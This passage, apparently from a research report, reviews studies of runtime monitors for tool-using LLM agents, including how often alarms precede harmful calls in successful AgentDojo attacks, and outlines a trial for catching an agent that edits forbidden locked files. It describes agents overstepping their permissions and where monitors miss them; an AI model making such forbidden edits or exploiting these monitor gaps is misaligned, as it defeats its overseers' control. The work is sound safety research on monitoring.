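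An alarm's timing matters as much as the number of violations it catches. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied a rule checker to records of 1,931 successful attacks on AgentDojo. The checker raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52 percent of them, only at that call in 18 percent, and never in 30 percent. The median early alarm came one call before the harmful one.

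Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, measured both quantities for monitors that predict failed tasks from the text. With thresholds set to allow alarms on 10 percent of successful runs, their monitor caught between 56 and 93 percent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught at least 81 percent on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to change much.

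For an agent that must not edit locked files, a fair trial could go like this:

1. Build pairs of tasks in which the same edit is allowed in one and forbidden in the other. In some of the allowed tasks, have the agent hesitate or refuse at first, so that the monitor can't succeed by detecting resistance. Keep violations about as rare as they are in ordinary use.
2. Train the state monitor and a text classifier on the same examples. Add a rule checker that reads the agent's actions and, if the company has one, a trusted record of the locks.
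3. Set each threshold on separate harmless tasks, with at least 59 independent ones for a limit of 5 percent of tasks. Don't change it afterwards.
4. Test on new tasks, a new type of rule and an updated version of the model. Count the violations caught, the number of calls between the first alarm and the violation, and the share of harmless tasks with any alarm.
5. Run the tasks again with the monitor able to block or redirect the agent, and follow each one to the end. Count the violations that still happen and the authorised tasks that the agent no longer completes.

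The trial should also record the decoded lock state just before every edit, including harmless ones. Researchers could then calculate the violation rate for edits where the agent's state was right and for edits where it was wrong, and check whether the monitor's misses were concentrated in one group.
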